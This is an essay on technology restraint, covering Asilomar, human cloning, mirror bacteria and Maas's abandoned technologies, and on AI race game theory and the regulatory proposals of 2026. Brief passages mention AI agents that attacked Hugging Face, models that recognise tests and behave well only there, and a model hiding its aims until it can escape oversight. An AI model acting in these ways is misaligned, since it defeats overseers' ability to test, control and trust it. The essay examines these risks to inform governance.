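In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments they judged riskier. For some experiments they would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

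The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Researchers who broke them could lose their funding, and local committees reviewed planned experiments. Private companies didn't have to comply. The agency relaxed the rules within a few years, after no harm had appeared.

This short pause redirected research toward safer methods and left a large industry free to grow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the strong control to a small, close community of scientists who relied on public money. It also offers three possible explanations for the good result. The scientists may have managed a real danger well, they may have taken a risk and been lucky, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

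### Human cloning

After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned cloning human babies, but the United States has no federal ban. Governments rely mainly on criminal law and the licensing of fertility clinics. A DNA test could also show whether a child was a clone. Thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born.

Cloning science has continued to advance. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, but they had to implant 79 embryos to do it. Trying this with people would probably cause many miscarriages.

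Sandberg attributes the success to the fact that hardly anyone wants a cloned child. Gene editing supports this explanation. Scientists had widely condemned editing embryos to make babies, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Many more parents want a healthier child than want a copy of an existing person, so disapproval alone may not hold gene editing back for as long.

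### Stopping mirror life before it exists

In 2024, scientists warned about mirror bacteria, whose reversed molecules might hide them from immune systems, and asked funders not to support attempts to create them. These scientists are trying to act at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when changing course is still easy.

Efforts to hold back mirror bacteria have several advantages. No company sells the bacteria, no army is known to want them, and only a few laboratories could make serious progress toward creating them. The most useful applications need only mirror molecules, not living cells.

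However, no treaty forbids work toward a living mirror cell, and no inspectors check for it. Biologists also have to decide where to stop. A mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins would help drug researchers make mirror molecules, but it would also bring a living mirror cell closer. The restraint has lasted two years so far, but nobody could have built a mirror cell in that time, so it will be better tested once someone can.

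### The technologies nobody remembers

Famous cases are a biased sample because people forget the weapons that countries considered but never built. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because they forget abandoned technologies more often than those that were built. Suppose governments consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 60 and abandon 40. If historians later remember 54 of those built and six of those abandoned, restraint will seem to succeed 10% of the time, although the true rate is 40%. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or abandonment,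 though he says many need much more study.

A list of abandoned technologies can also overstate how often societies have shown restraint, because it will include some that were too expensive or never worked. Nuclear-powered aircraft would have been dangerous, but they were also heavy and costly, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary. Such a case is weak evidence of whether a government would give up a working technology it badly wanted.

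### What made restraint work?

Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. He adds that no ban he examined was completely effective. The table rates the cases above and AI on five similar conditions. The ratings are rough judgments.

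| | Visible harm | Available substitutes | Few producers | Cheap verification | Weak military or commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Human cloning | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
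| Mirror life | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, so far |
| Advanced AI | Partly | Partly | Chips yes, copied models no | Large training runs partly, software no | No |

CFCs meet nearly every condition, and the Montreal Protocol is the clearest success. But none of the conditions is strictly necessary. Biologists paused recombinant DNA research before it had hurt anyone, and nuclear weapons have spread slowly despite their enormous military value. The table can't show how much each condition matters, because even yes-or-no ratings would allow 32 combinations and there are only a few historical cases.

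Some of AI's harm is already visible, such as the break-ins of 2026, but the worst dangers are still predictions, as they were for recombinant DNA. Specialized programs can replace more general systems for some uses. For example, a program can help design a drug without being able to run a company. But these programs are less attractive to a customer who wants one system to do everything.

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its supply chain. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a few factories produce almost all of the most advanced chips, and training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor chips.

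The advantage may not last, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train now would take about 400 in five years at the low end, or fewer than 30 in two years at the high end. Uranium enrichment has never become easier nearly that fast.

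A finished model is even harder to control. It can run on a few chips, and the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The closest precedent is encryption software, which scrambles messages. Until 1996 the United States restricted its export as if it were a weapon, but the policy largely failed because people could copy the code and send it over the internet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will be even harder to check than biological weapons, partly because the same software can have civilian and military uses. Past agreements offer limited help because most of those with verification covered nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen such nuclear agreements since the Second World War, but only two major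 ones in other areas of arms control.

AI is hard to hold back mainly because companies, armies and more than a billion users want it, whereas almost nobody wanted human clones. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) therefore describes broad bans on AI as unlikely to succeed. There is better precedent for narrower rules, such as the 1995 agreement to ban laser weapons designed to blind people. Countries agreed to that ban before any army had used the weapons in battle, and they left all other uses of lasers alone.

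The timing of a restriction matters as much as its scope. Barnett points out that a government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Restraint would be much easier to verify before anyone trained the model, but the evidence of danger would also be weaker then.

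## Can governments and companies steer AI together?

Holding back before anyone trains a dangerous model works only if rivals hold back too. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging slower AI development, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have released more capable models since then. Their leaders may still have been sincere, because a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival.

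### When does it pay to race?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race to build AGI. Each cell of the table gives the outcome's value to A, then its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

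These numbers could come from valuing domination of the other country at 4, being dominated at 0, and an even chance of either at 2. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

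Now suppose any race, whether one country or both take part, has a 50% chance of ending in a catastrophe as bad for everyone as being dominated. The value of racing then falls by half.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. Both countries want both to hold back, and the only obstacle is that neither can be sure the other will.

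With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe passes 25%, because a 75% chance of getting 4 averages 3. Above that level, the more dangerous A thinks a race would be, the less it needs to trust B before cooperating.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | No amount of trust is enough |
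| 30% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 7% |

The exact percentages depend on the invented payoffs, but the example shows why beliefs about technical risk matter for diplomacy. Both governments have to believe in the danger for both to hold back. If A puts the risk at 50% and B puts it at 5%, B will race whatever A does, and A will race too if it understands what B believes. WLRN reported that two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A government that holds this view will see its choices as the first table shows them.

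Doubts about the benefits of winning an AI race can have the same effect as fear of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country might need a very large lead in AI to dominate its rivals, and would struggle to keep it. Rivals could steal the leader's models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centers. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, and because of the danger they lower that of a mutual race from 2 to 1.

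Their changes don't quite produce a stag hunt. If racing alone and shared restraint are both worth 3, country A loses nothing by racing when country B holds back and gains by racing when B races, so a country unsure what its rival will do should still race. Their case also depends on racing making the rival more likely to race, which the table leaves out.

The hardest case is a rival that is certain to race. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −4 instead of 0, and B's project alone has a 50% chance of causing one. If A holds back, it gets −2 on average. If joining the race would raise the risk to 90%, A would average −3.4 by joining, so it should hold back even though B won't. If joining would leave the risk at 50%, A would average −1 by joining, so it should race. A government has to estimate how much danger its own project adds, and it has a motive to choose a low figure.

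In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. That is harder to defend now because, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top economic and security priority.

### How the number of racers changes the risk

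Real races have more than two competitors, and each can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a level of skill and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

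The result depends on the number of teams, *n*; how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, *μ*; and enmity, *e*, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When no team knows its own skill or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams or the enmity can therefore halve the safety level.

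The table applies their formulas to a case where the largest possible gap in skill counts twice as much as the gap between full safety and none.

| | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
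| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor how close their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

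There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and they are less likely to win against many competitors. When skill and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own.

The finding about information complicates regulation, because regulators need companies to disclose a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks. A reasonable compromise would be to give inspectors full access but publish only whether each company is following the rules, so rivals learn about one another's safety without learning exactly who is ahead.

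Having many teams creates another problem, even if none of them is hostile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. If each project makes its own honest estimate of the danger, the most optimistic project goes ahead first, and its mistake affects everyone.

### What governments could require

Limits or licenses for training apply earliest. They could stop a company from building a system that nobody knows how to control, and a system that is never built can't be stolen. The regulator needs a threshold it can measure and a way to find out who is training what. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the center could in effect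 ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on AI fails if it measures the wrong thing. Computing power is easy to count, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount a dangerous model needs. A limit on abilities is closer to the concern, but it requires good tests and a careful definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and their summary defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Read broadly, that definition would also ban AGI, including systems that could do valuable medical research but could not overpower anyone.

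Testing before release could stop the public release of models that help people make viruses or hack into hospitals. This requires skilled staff, tests that predict how models really behave, and the power to refuse approval. An order that Trump signed in June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Compliance is voluntary, and the order explicitly avoids creating a license. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, the Associated Press reports.

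Testing fails when a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, or when the danger comes before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI, so a check on public products might not have stopped them. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use too.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, which gives it a reason to be careful about dangers that no regulator has thought of. The SAFE AI Act would extend liability to unintended actions that a model takes against outsiders, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation. Liability works only if a court can trace the harm to a developer and the developer can afford to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more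 than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Nobody could sue after human extinction either, so liability is best suited to moderate accidents.

Tracking computing hardware could expose a large secret training run, and the other measures depend on it if some companies or countries want to cheat. Governments would need to record who owns the most advanced chips and inspect large data centers. Smuggling is the obvious weakness. According to Hashim and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at congressional hearings in early December that he had been unaware his company's chips were being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. If the world's leading AI chip designer can lose track of its own products, a registry that relies on sellers' reports won't be enough. Tracking also does little to control a finished model, which needs few chips to run.

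An international agreement could stop the race itself. It would need the United States and China, inspectors whom both accept, and a penalty for cheating. Verification can help even if the two governments never agree about the danger. In the first payoff table, a country gains 1 point by racing while the other holds back. If the penalty is 2 points, cheating loses points on average when inspectors catch more than half of all cheats. If the penalty is only 1 point, better inspections can't make up for it, because even a cheat who was certain to be caught would end up no worse off than an honest country.

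Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors propose instead that countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow progress for a while, but they see serious dangers. They argue that better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centers unnecessary, leaving less to target. If projects became too secure to hack, countries could threaten only missile strikes, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in a data center could start a war between nuclear powers.

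### The case against steering

The most direct objection is that a measure strong enough to delay danger also delays cures and economic growth. US Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. How much delay is worth accepting depends on the estimates of risk and death rates that Bostrom and his critics dispute. How much a rule delays the benefits of AI also depends on what it covers. A limit on AI that improves itself would leave hospitals free to adopt existing diagnostic systems, while a general limit on computing power might not.

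Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. OpenAI has called for compulsory testing, independent audits and a binding national framework. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this to both genuine concern and business interest, since compulsory reviews favor large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. If audits cost every company $20 million, they would take up 0.1% of a $20 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers of weaker models. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another US bill, based its audit requirements partly on a company's revenue and resources.

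Having fewer leading companies could reduce risk if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that extra teams usually add to it. But if there were only two or three companies, one of them, or a government that controlled them, could more easily monopolize the most powerful AI.

State power is the more serious objection, and it became less theoretical in June. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* recounts. Two weeks later the department let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again.

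The government had acted on a report that someone could bypass the safeguards on the models and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such orders can gradually become a rule that nobody debated in public. The department had long held that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. One of Anthropic's customers is challenging the order in court.

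The June order shows that a government can take a leading model away from the public almost overnight. That power is useful in an emergency, but it also lets officials decide which companies may use the best AI. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, said the government's role in choosing early users could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department for labeling it a supply chain risk. Independent courts, published criteria and a right of appeal would make abuse less likely, but they would also slow emergency action.

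The last objection is that rivals may not join, so controls on American companies alone could leave a less careful country in the lead. The best Chinese models are not far behind. This is a good argument against a long one-sided halt, but a weaker one against measures such as audits and better security, which may delay a company by only weeks. Followers also learn from the leader's published methods and outputs, so slowing the leader would slow them somewhat too.

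### What binds and what is only declared

Most of the steering that governments announced in 2025 and 2026 has no legal force.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding | Cover only providers that want to do business in the EU |
| US export-control order of June | Binding, under challenge in court | Aimed at one company and at foreign access |
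| White House Accord | Voluntary | No limit on the pace of development |
| Paris Call | Declaration | The United States and China have not signed |
| Three bills in the US Congress | Proposals | None has passed |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Leaders are not due to agree on it until November 2027 |

The EU has the broadest binding powers. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. That may be less than it expects to gain from being first, so the power to keep a model out of the European market probably matters more.

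In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for the most advanced models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the federal level, the main commitment is the White House Accord, which six companies signed on September 29. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and board oversight at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

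Under the accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have now agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It still has some value, because outsiders will be able to see in a few weeks whether the companies have kept their promises, and keeping small promises is one way for rivals in a stag hunt to build trust.

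Congress is considering stronger rules. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is also the only one with Republican support, from a single backer.

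The SAFE AI Act would let the government issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR has measured, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double five times in those months, a 32-fold increase, so lawmakers would be writing rules for models far more capable than any they had seen.

International commitments are even looser. On November 9 Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised some independent testing, early warnings of serious problems and a readiness to shut systems down. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.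 AWP's *KI-Risiken* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks behind the initiative, but the United States did not sign.

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to go further. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, under which people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. AI would serve science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents these as principles for negotiation, with technical standards to follow.

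The leaders' summit is on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If Kokotajlo is right about the intelligence explosion, it could start before the leaders meet. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a similar deadline on November 23, when he called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

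China's position is less clear. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it signed a statement in favor of safe and trustworthy AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign, but it has not signed the Paris Call. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, and an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If China's leaders share that fear, they may see AI as a stag hunt. But a published essay is weak evidence of what a government would do, and American officials would have to believe that the fear is real.

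Britain's change of position is more encouraging. In February 2025 it declined to sign even a general statement, and 21 months later its prime minister was asking other countries to agree on specific safeguards. Trump's position has changed less. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Public calls to slow down have also become more specific. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, but did not explain how to enforce the ban. IBTimes UK reports that by November 2026 Amodei was proposing risk assessments, independent evaluators and legal measures to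 manage the pace of development. Such laws would let his company slow down without falling behind, provided that they applied to its rivals too.

### Which dangers could these measures reduce?

The measures are best suited to preventing engineered pandemics and cyberattacks. Testers can check whether a model gives dangerous help without having to determine its goals, and the company can then restrict it. The main gap is still models that anyone can download.

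Loss of control is harder to prevent. Limits on self-improving AI and tests before internal use could give researchers time to find problems in weaker systems. Release tests and liability would add little protection against a model that hid its aims until it could escape. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. This would help as long as every copy was still on computers the developers controlled.

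Outside auditors could make it harder for a company's leaders to stage a coup, particularly if they looked for hidden loyalties in the company's models. They would offer less protection against a head of state who appointed them and decided which companies received the best AI.

None of the measures would do much about gradual disempowerment. An AI system that replaces a worker, advises a minister or writes the news may pass every safety test, because it is doing what its owner wants. It causes no incident for a company to report, and a court would struggle to award damages for a small loss of political influence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this danger among the risks that racing makes worse. An agreement to slow down would therefore give societies longer to adapt, but it would not remove the causes. Taxes on AI companies and shares for citizens would address the causes more directly,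 but the negotiations of 2026 have concentrated on dangerous models.
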